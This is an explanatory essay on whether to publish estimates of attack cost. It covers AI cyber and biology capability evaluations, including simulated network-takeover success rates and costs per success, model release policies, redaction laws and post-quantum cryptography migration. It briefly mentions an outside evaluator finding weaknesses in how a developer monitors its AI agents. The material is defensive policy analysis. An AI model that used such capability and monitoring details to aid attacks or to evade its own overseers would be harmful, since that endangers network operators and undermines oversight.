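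Biologists now have to consider what AI models can learn from published data, as well as what people can. A table linking genetic changes to a virus's behaviour may be hard for a non-specialist to use, but developers can train a model on many such tables and let others use it to make predictions. AI developers also have to decide how much to reveal when they test models for biological risk.

In February 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments and research institutions sort pathogen data into Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Most biological data would remain open. The strictest controls would cover the small share that could teach an AI model how to make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Approved researchers could still use those data, for example on a secure system that blocks downloads.

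Some developers have already limited their training data voluntarily. The team behind Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from a wide range of organisms, left out viruses that infect animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. But this does little to stop a determined expert who has the model, because they can train it further on viral sequences from public databases.

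Restrictions would therefore work best for data that nobody has released yet. The mutations described in the H5N1 papers are the kind of information that the proposal aims to control, but they have been public since 2012. Restricting new data would also hinder defenders, because the same models could help them predict which strains will spread and which vaccines will work. Defenders would need quick and fair decisions about access, including for laboratories in poorer countries where new strains often appear first. IBBIS has shown that an organisation can manage access to one set of files, but nobody has yet tried this for a whole field.

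## What do AI developers publish about dangerous capabilities?

AI developers must decide how much to reveal about their models and training data. Before releasing a model, the larger companies test whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and they often publish the results. These results are a form of attack-cost estimate because they show how much time, money or skill the model could save an attacker.

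A quantum attack on RSA needs a machine that nobody has built, but an AI model tested for dangerous capabilities already exists, and anyone may be able to use it for a few dollars. The model is therefore close to a working tool, and its developer has to decide both whether to publish the test result and whom to let use the model.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It chose a staged release, publishing the versions in steps while watching for misuse. The first version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with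 774 million in August and the one with 1.5 billion in November.

According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI gave four research organisations early access during those nine months so that they could study misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text. Partners had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

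Students copied GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. One of them, Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich, meant to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it could be done. That was six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and three months before it released the largest version, so Leahy's decision not to publish made little difference.

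OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it, but no harmful code and few explicit plans. OpenAI's staff attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

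By November the company had concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could rebuild the model from what the company had already published. It also urged laboratories to talk to each other more about unpublished work, since it had mostly failed to learn how far other groups had got.

The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that GPT-2's staged release worked. The model needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages, so it may not have been much use to propagandists anyway. A developer can also lose control of a model between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service in 2022, and that the model's weights, the files needed to run it independently, leaked 12 days later.

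### Publication norms and private research

OpenAI shared its experience with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities. In 2021 the Partnership recommended that authors discuss possible harms in their papers, that laboratories consider those harms earlier in a project, and that conferences review risky work separately. It did not specify how much harm should stop researchers from publishing.

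The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied Szilard's campaign, had already adopted a much stricter rule in 2018, when it announced that it would keep new research private unless it specifically decided to publish a result. It feared that its ideas could speed up the development of dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to think freely without first asking whether each idea was safe to share. In 2020 MIRI said that this research had progressed less than it had hoped. Other researchers could learn little from this result because they had not seen most of the work.

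Companies also became more secretive, for mixed reasons. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's scores on many exams but left out its size, hardware, training data and training method. The report cited both competition and safety. Either could explain the omissions, since the same details would help both rival companies and careless or malicious developers. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was a less important reason than competition, though he expected that to change.

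### Success rates in simulated cyberattacks

Some of the clearest figures now come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave results for a new Anthropic model. AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

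Readers can use these figures to estimate the cost per success. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the average cost per success is c/p. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, attempts that use the full allowance cost $1,000 each. With p at 0.3, the average cost per success is then about $3,300.

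Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A true rate anywhere between about 11% and 60% would fit the result, so at the same price per attempt, a success could cost from about $1,700 to $9,300. The simulation was also easier than most real attacks. The attacker started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

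A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, which would halve the cost per success. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also estimates how difficult a task a model can do reliably, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought the length of tasks that models could do this reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost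 sixfold.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not say by how much because its test set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them. AISI had also limited each task to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, so its results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

### Restricted models and sealed flaws

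Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview's abilities while limiting who could use the model, a form of tiered access. On the day of the announcement, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic launched Project Glasswing at the same time, to use the model to protect critical software. OpenAI also planned to limit the release of a model, according to an Axios report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*.

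Companies also publish threshold findings. A company decides how much capability would call for stronger safeguards, then reports whether a new model has reached that level. Often the company can't determine whether it has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that their tests could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. Attackers learn less from a threshold finding than from a success rate, but defenders also have less to plan with.

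Mythos Preview and other Claude models have also found thousands of flaws in real software. An unpatched flaw is much closer to an attack method than a test score is, so Anthropic keeps the details secret at first. Its public dashboard instead lists a cryptographic commitment for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report (Anthropic, 2026). Each commitment is a hash of the flaw's details, like the hash that Google published for its secret circuit.

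Anthropic publishes only the hash and a date for each flaw until it has told the software's maintainers. It then adds when a model found the flaw and how serious it is. It names the software and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

A hash lets readers check the details later, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is real. The listed date comes from Anthropic's own records, so it can be earlier than the hash. But withdrawn entries stay in the list, which makes it harder for Anthropic to hide its mistakes.

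The dashboard also supplies figures that critics had said were missing in April. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that Anthropic had advertised thousands of flaws in its launch material, while the model's 244-page safety report gave neither a count of them nor a false-positive rate. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. But Anthropic had hired those firms, and it had reported another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the firms' review.

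Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, or about 12%. Anthropic's models had produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws. Maintainers can't patch flaws as quickly as the models find them, so publishing the details at that speed would give attackers far more unpatched flaws to choose from.

### The novice biology trial

The largest public test of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks unconnected so that nobody could make anything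 dangerous.

One trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process.

People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but even this could have been chance. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

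The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, but far fewer people succeeded than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but better evidence against a very large effect for beginners using the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

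An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and approved its publication. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that helped pay for the trial. AI companies benefit from a reassuring result, but the researchers had little room to shape the result because they had registered their main analysis before they knew who was in which group.

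The decision to publish was probably easy, because the result would give an attacker little encouragement. A large effect would have made the board's choice much harder. If such boards block alarming results more often than reassuring ones, the published studies will make AI look safer than it is. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI tests, offers a partial remedy by having developers explain how they handle tests they ran but did not report.

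### What the reports leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that test a model's capabilities. It sets out 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Under these criteria, a report should state, for example, how many questions a test had, how human experts scored and which result would have changed the company's conclusion. The criteria assess only the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks if the report describes it properly.

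Some of these details could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer leave them out if the developer shows them to an independent body, such as AISI, and the report includes a statement from that body. A developer can also black out part of an example question. The sample by McCaslin and colleagues omits the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but a reader can still see what kind of answer the test demands and how long it is.

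Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they let the companies dispute their grades before finalizing them. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers prompted the model, or stated what results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

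These omissions can hide real changes in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer. When the test's designers required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published human scores to the comparison and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and probably matched them on the other three, though the humans had taken a harder version of one test.

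The table compares these reports with the two AISI posts and the novice trial. Most of STREAM's questions also make sense for simulated cyberattacks and human trials, although it was not written for them.

| | AISI, 2026 | Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Company reports, spring 2025 | STREAM's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | outline of each simulation | description and pass mark for each task | subject and format, no examples | an example, with dangerous parts blacked out |
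| Success rates | yes, with the number of attempts | yes, with margins of error | yes, but margins of error and human scores only in some | all of these |
| Money spent | token limits, no prices | hours worked and tokens used | no consistent figures | no criterion |
| Prompts | none | summary of how people used the models | partial description | full description, or a statement from an outside body |
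| Failures | failed attempts and unfinished simulations | mostly null result, and where people got stuck | no results that would have changed the conclusion | those results, stated in advance if possible |

STREAM has no criterion for money, which is surprising because the price of running a model is the part of a test most like a traditional attack-cost estimate. The hardest decision is whether to publish prompts. Outsiders need them to tell whether testers got the best out of a model, but a prompt that works is also part of a method for misusing the model. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold such details because they could help attackers or because they are commercially valuable. OpenAI gave the same two reasons for withholding details about GPT-4.

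### What the law lets developers redact

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public has no right to see those summaries.

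New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 let developers redact the public copy of their safety plan, but state officials could ask for a nearly complete one. Lawmakers then amended the act to follow California's law more closely, and the amended act permits similar redactions.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which a company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note that the code also requires independent outsiders to test models, and that a new Illinois law requires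 large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

All these rules protect trade secrets as well as public safety, so readers may not be able to tell which reason led to a redaction, as with the omissions in the GPT-4 report. California's requirement that developers justify each redaction helps, though readers still have to rely on the developer's own explanation.

Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether redactions affected their conclusions. In a first trial of this kind in March 2026, an evaluator from the research organisation METR spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how it monitors its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Expanding External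 Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes a more modest option, in which companies answer yes-or-no questions about their internal tests.

### Do the numbers advertise models to attackers?

Attackers can learn from a published success rate that a model is worth trying. AISI's results also rank models by name, which could help an attacker choose one. They show that the newest models keep improving as the token budget grows, which suggests that an attacker would benefit from spending more. McCaslin and colleagues accept that details of a test can create information and attention hazards. OpenAI saw some of this with GPT-2, when press coverage prompted discussion of misuse that soon faded.

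The usual reply is that governments can't make sensible policy without the numbers. AISI says it tracks cyber capabilities to help governments prepare, and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. McCaslin and colleagues add that published tests help officials avoid both too much caution and too little, and give them time to put safeguards in place.

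Without public figures, officials and customers would depend more on developers' own descriptions of their models. A company may exaggerate its model's capabilities to attract customers, as critics accused Anthropic of doing, or understate them to avoid regulation. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning. AISI has no model to sell, so its figures are more credible, although it depends on developers for early access to new models.

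Governments could get the numbers privately, as the EU's AI Office does. But the organisations that run vulnerable networks also have to decide how fast to improve their defences, and, like the users of RSA, they are too numerous to brief privately. AISI could publish the trend without naming the models, which would do less to advertise the most capable ones to attackers. But outsiders would then find it harder to check developers' claims about particular models, and attackers would lose little because they could compare the publicly available models themselves.

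The exposure-window model supports publishing the scores, at least with plausible numbers. Suppose a test result leads organisations to finish securing their networks five weeks sooner, so d = 0.1, and saves an attacker two months of trying different AI models, so a = 0.17. If anyone can use the AI model, most attackers would soon discover its abilities anyway. With r = 0.9, their average gain is only about six days. If the developer restricts access, attackers gain even less until a similar AI model becomes available.

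Publishing the report could help attackers more than defenders if it also includes the prompts that made the attack work. If those prompts would save an attacker six months, but half of attackers would have found them anyway, attackers gain three months on average, compared with five weeks for defenders.

Published scores can also give false reassurance. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that most tests tend to underestimate the worst case, and AISI's token limits have that effect. A low score may only mean that the testers spent too little or prompted the model badly, and an attacker with more time could do better. A report that omits the test's budget and conditions could therefore lead defenders to wait too long.

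## Do defenders change their plans when an estimate is published?

The case for publishing an attack-cost estimate depends on defenders acting on it. Post-quantum migration is a good test of whether they do, because researchers lowered their estimates several times in 2025 and 2026 while governments and companies were setting migration dates.

### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca gave defenders a simple way to check whether they have started early enough. Let x be the number of years their data must stay secret, y the number of years their migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can carry out the attack. If

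x + y > z,

then an adversary who records messages during the migration will be able to read some of them while they are still sensitive. The exposure-window model gives the same condition for recorded messages, but Mosca counts everything from today.

An estimate in qubits doesn't give z directly, because someone also has to guess how fast the machines will grow. Cloudflare, an American company whose network carries traffic for many websites, made such a guess in *2025年のポスト量子インターネットの現状* ("The state of the post-quantum internet in 2025", October 2025). It assumed that Google would double its number of physical qubits every 18 months, which is much faster than Google has managed so far. Google would then reach one million qubits in 2045 and 20 million in 2052. On that guess, Gidney's 2025 estimate for RSA-2048 brought the attack seven years closer.

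Suppose that in 2025 a hospital has records that must stay secret for 15 years and needs 10 years to replace its encryption, so x + y is 25. Under the older estimate z is 27, which leaves the hospital two years to spare. Under Gidney's estimate z is 20, and an adversary could read records sent in the last five years of the migration before their 15 years are up. To prevent this, the hospital would have to finish migrating in five years instead of ten.

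Digital signatures need a different calculation. Computers use them for authentication, such as confirming that a website is genuine or checking an update before installing it. Forging a signature requires a working quantum computer, so an adversary gains little by recording signatures today. For most signatures x is therefore zero, and defenders are late only if y > z. While z seemed to be well over ten years, they could reasonably leave signatures until last.

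### Which deadlines came first

| Date | Event | Connection with the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US national security systems receive deadlines between 2030 and 2033 | earlier than the low estimates |
| 2024 | NIST's draft plan: deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, disallow them after 2035 | earlier than the low estimates |
| May 2025 | Gidney: under one million qubits for RSA-2048 | |
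| 25 March 2026 | Google sets a 2029 target | names estimates among its reasons |
| 31 March 2026 | Google and Oratomic publish lower estimates for elliptic curves | |
| 7 April 2026 | Cloudflare sets a 2029 target | cites both papers |
| 22 June 2026 | US executive order: encryption by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | cites no estimate |
| 2 December 2026 | NSA calls for faster migration | follows private disclosures |
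| 3 December 2026 | Cloudflare moves its target to 2027 | cites research accelerated by AI |

Governments set the main migration deadlines in 2022 and 2024, before the estimates fell sharply in 2025 and 2026, so the deadlines cannot have been a response to those lower estimates. Officials could, however, already read the 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits.

Google's target is harder to classify. SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) reported it on 25 March, six days before either of the two March papers appeared, although EFF and Cloudflare both attribute the target to those papers. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* bases the date on progress in hardware, error correction and "quantum factoring resource estimates". Gidney had found the improvement for elliptic curves about a year earlier, so the people who set the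 target may well have known about it. If they did, the estimate changed Google's plans before it was public, which is evidence that estimates matter to defenders but not that publishing them does.

Cloudflare is the clearest case of a defender responding to publication. A week after the papers appeared, Cloudflare (2026) cited them in *Cloudflare targets 2029 for full post-quantum security* as the reason for its new date. It had concentrated on encryption, to protect messages that adversaries might be recording, but now made authentication its top priority because an attacker with a quantum computer could use a single forgotten login key to enter a system. Cloudflare does not build quantum computers, so it depends more than Google does on what others publish.

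President Trump's executive order is much weaker evidence. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) directs federal agencies to convert their most important systems and officials to propose a rule requiring many contractors to comply by the end of 2030. It mentions the danger of recorded data but cites no estimate. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), refers only to "the accelerating quantum industry".

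Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) notes that the order came soon after the new research and made the deadline about five years earlier for many organisations. The timing makes it plausible that the research influenced the order, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the administration had already made post-quantum cryptography part of its national cyber strategy in March. The estimates may have led officials to choose earlier dates, but they did not start the policy.

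In December the NSA acted on unpublished findings. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. The NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their encryption upgrades immediately. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* says it also advised them to isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix right away. The NSA and two other agencies also said that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

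A day later, Cloudflare brought its own deadline forward by two years because of research accelerated by AI (*Cloudflare will be fully post-quantum in 2027*, 2026). A government can therefore convey urgency without publishing the reason for it, at least to organisations that already trust its warnings.

### How one expert read the papers

Filippo Valsorda maintains cryptographic software for the programming language Go, so many other programmers depend on his choices. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) explains why he changed his advice shortly after the March papers. He had spent months drafting an article advising engineers to replace key exchange at once but take their time over signatures, because post-quantum signatures are much larger than the old ones and he wanted engineers to redesign their systems to fit them. That advice assumed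 a deadline of 2035. He decided that a 2029 deadline left no time for the redesign, so engineers would have to use the large signatures in systems built for small ones.

Valsorda admits that he does not understand all the physics in the papers, so he relied on what experts were saying and doing. Two of Google's security specialists had committed to 2029, Aaronson had compared the situation to the disappearance of fission research in 1940, and speakers at a specialist conference a few weeks earlier had given much shorter timelines than they had two years before. Valsorda had also heard rumours of progress, and had already been telling people privately that his view was changing. The papers were only part of what persuaded him, though they let him justify the change in public.

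He argues that engineers should ask whether they can be sure that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer won't exist in 2030, rather than wait for proof that one will. He doesn't see how a non-expert could put the chance below 1% after hearing what the experts say, and he thinks anything higher is an unacceptable risk for users. A defender who reasons like this would change plans in response to an estimate that makes an early attack hard to rule out, even if the attack remains unlikely.

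The published estimate was enough for Valsorda and Cloudflare to make this decision without seeing Google's secret circuits. Valsorda found the zero-knowledge proof rather silly, because he was certain that others would work out the circuit before anyone had a machine to run it on.

The estimates led Valsorda to give up a safety margin so that defenders could act faster. He had accepted the idea of hybrid signatures, which combine an old scheme with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. He now advises against them in most cases, because they would take time to agree on and would help only if someone broke the new scheme with an ordinary computer before quantum computers arrived. He could be wrong about the new schemes.

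Critics gained a reason to raise this risk at the end of November, when Anthropic published new mathematical results on lattice problems, on which the main post-quantum schemes depend. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Valsorda's choice still looks sensible, but it replaced one uncertain risk with another.

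### What has changed on the internet

At the start of 2025, 29% of human web traffic through Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption (InfoQ, 2025). The share reached about half by early December, then passed 65% by 7 April 2026 and two-thirds by late June. Bots use post-quantum encryption less than people do. Across all requests, the share was 57.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). These figures cover only Cloudflare's network.

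Most of this growth happened before the March 2026 papers, and the share of human traffic using the new encryption barely rose in the three months after them. heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the growth to browser updates. Cloudflare had switched on its side of the encryption in 2022, so each time a browser maker did the same, millions of people began using it without deciding to. The growth came from a few companies that had planned years ahead, and the 2026 estimates came too late to affect them.

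Goldberg and Voci wrote for Cloudflare in June 2026 that the move to post-quantum signatures had "only just begun" (*The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*). A browser maker and a company like Cloudflare can together do most of the work of upgrading encryption, but upgrading signatures requires changes to browsers and servers and by the organisations that issue and record website certificates.

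Defenders then have to switch off the old signatures, because an attacker could otherwise force a connection to use them. Goldberg and Voci recall that after a serious attack on an old web protocol in 2014, many servers kept supporting it for older browsers, and engineers took years to remove it. The executive order directs agencies to "transition" but does not specify whether they must switch off the old schemes.

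The 2026 estimates could have the most effect on signatures, since much of that work remains to be done. Cloudflare planned to support post-quantum authentication on connections to its customers' own servers by mid-2026, and Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS45* shows that it now does. In April, it planned to add this support for website visitors by mid-2027. Google is adding post-quantum signatures to Android 17.

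Bitcoin has further to go, although Google addressed its March warning to cryptocurrency users in particular. Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031* reports that an advisory board at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase warned that about seven million bitcoins, roughly a third of those in existence, are at risk. Babbush and Neven point to experimental post-quantum systems on some blockchains, so the technology is available, but Bitcoin's users still have to agree to adopt it. Valsorda warns that if the quantum computer arrives before they switch, systems of this kind will have to either let thieves take people's accounts or lock the owners out.

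### Do regulators matter more than estimates?

Ivezic thinks organisations should stop trying to predict when the attack will come. In *The Coming CRQC Blackout* he argues that regulators, insurers, investors and clients have already set the deadlines, and that these "were never derived from the open literature". The order of events partly supports him, as does SecureWorld's *2030 Clock Is Ticking* (2026), which describes business leaders as comfortable with a threat they expected in the mid-2030s until the executive order in June. The March estimates had apparently not been enough to worry them.

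Regulators can also reach people who don't read papers about quantum computing. Goldberg and Voci think the rules for contractors may be the most important part of the order, because a company that changes its products for the government will usually sell the same products to hospitals, banks and small businesses. Cloudflare sells such products and benefits from such rules, but federal purchasing has spread other internet standards before.

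Still, Ivezic goes too far. He argues for openness because defenders plan from the papers, which would make no sense if the papers had no effect on deadlines. Cloudflare changed its date because of two papers, 11 weeks before the order and with no legal duty to do so. The R Street Institute's *Statement on executive order to secure the U.S. against advanced cryptographic attacks* calls federal leadership "necessary but insufficient" and says that market forces were already moving. Regulators also need a basis for choosing a date, and without public estimates they would have to rely on classified assessments that companies could not check.

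### Readers who dismissed the threat

Some people treat each lower estimate as more hype. Valsorda mentions satirical papers about an abacus and a dog that mock the tiny numbers quantum computers have factored. In *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing timelines*, a Hacker News discussion of his post, one commenter objected that the record still stood at 15 and 21, and wondered about the real intentions behind the rush. The commenter's stronger point was that someone had broken SIDH, a proposed post-quantum scheme, with an ordinary computer a few years earlier.

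These critics doubt that anyone will build the machine, though they don't dispute the calculations behind the estimates. A lower qubit count does little to change their minds while the factoring record stays the same. Cloudflare agrees that the record is unimpressive but calls it a bad guide. Even on conservative estimates, it expects quantum computers to break RSA-2048 less than three years after they overtake ordinary computers at factoring. A defender who waits for the record to improve would therefore have too little time to replace their signatures.

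The sceptics have some reason for doubt, because Ivezic has documented a series of companies that falsely claimed to have broken strong encryption or to be close to breaking it. A reader who has seen several false alarms may ignore a sound estimate too. A few jokes and a forum comment are not enough evidence to show how common dismissal is.

### How much time an estimate buys

The March estimates and the experts' reaction to them led Valsorda to move his planning date from 2035 to 2029, six years earlier. Six years is an upper limit on d in the exposure-window model, because d depends on when defenders finish, not on what they announce. Cloudflare has met at least one of its milestones, but in December 2026 it was too early to tell whether it would finish on time.

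An estimate is most useful to organisations that control their own systems and have already done some of the work. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019, and its April roadmap still allowed about three years to finish. A less prepared organisation would need longer, so an estimate is not much use unless it appears several years before the machine does.

Most organisations cannot install post-quantum products until their suppliers sell them. In June 2026, US officials still listed routers, email servers, databases and login management systems among the products for which post-quantum versions were not widely available. An estimate can persuade a hospital to demand such versions in its next contract. The hospital may gain a year or two, but more of that time will probably come from the contractor rules than from any paper.

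Bitcoin's users have gained the least so far. They received the most specific warning, but they can't use the time it gave them until they agree on a replacement. DES also stayed in use for decades after its critics published an estimate of the cost of breaking it.

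## What does the public lose when estimates are withheld?

Defenders can't plan from an estimate they never see. Withholding it also makes it harder for everyone else to correct mistakes, dismiss false claims, forecast progress and judge whether the people keeping the secret have good reasons.

### Errors that outsiders cannot correct

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. If Anthropic had withheld the attack, NIST might have spent more months on a scheme that was weaker than its designers believed.

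Checking such results takes a lot of work. Claude needed about a week to develop a better attack on a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. A group that works in secret has to do all its own checking, and it has less reason to be thorough because no outsider can embarrass it. The mistake about the supposed new botulinum toxin came out only after other laboratories received the bacterium.

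Published attacks also help people decide how long keys should be. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a number with 250 decimal digits, in a computation that would have taken one processor core 2,700 years. Nadia Heninger, who was on the team, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records were needed to update recommended key sizes. Without them, the people who set those sizes would have to guess how much attacks had improved.

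### Secrecy as cover for false claims

In 2023 the researcher Ed Gerck claimed to have broken RSA-2048 with a method that could run on a phone or an ordinary computer, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Scientist Claims Quantum RSA-2048 Encryption Cracking Breakthrough*. When the news site BankInfoSecurity asked whether he would demonstrate it, he replied that he had broken a public key but added, "We cannot risk impersonation," according to an extract reposted by the forum user dugmeup. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said he would believe the claim when people could send Gerck numbers and get back their prime factors.

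Gerck could have backed his claim without revealing a stranger's private key, which would let anyone impersonate that person. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of numbers that protect nobody and offered prizes for factoring them. The prizes have ended, but some of the numbers remain unfactored, and anyone can check an answer by division. Hallam-Baker (2023), in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA*, wrote that Gerck had been around cryptography long enough to know this, and concluded from his failure to publish a factor that he had not broken RSA.

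In 2019, the company Crown Sterling factored RSA keys of a length that others had first factored twenty years earlier, and its chief executive said the problem extended to longer keys. Schneier (2019), in *Crown Sterling Claims to Factor RSA Keylengths First Factored Twenty Years Ago*, replied that the world would take the company seriously once it factored an unsolved challenge number, and that it could do so without revealing its technique.

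Ivezic generalizes this in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, arguing that anyone who can really break encryption can prove it without revealing how. He fears that people will need this rule more as laboratories publish less. When researchers published nearly everything, the lack of a paper was good evidence against a claim. But once readers expect laboratories to hide their best results, a fraudster can explain the missing paper by saying that export controls forbid publication.

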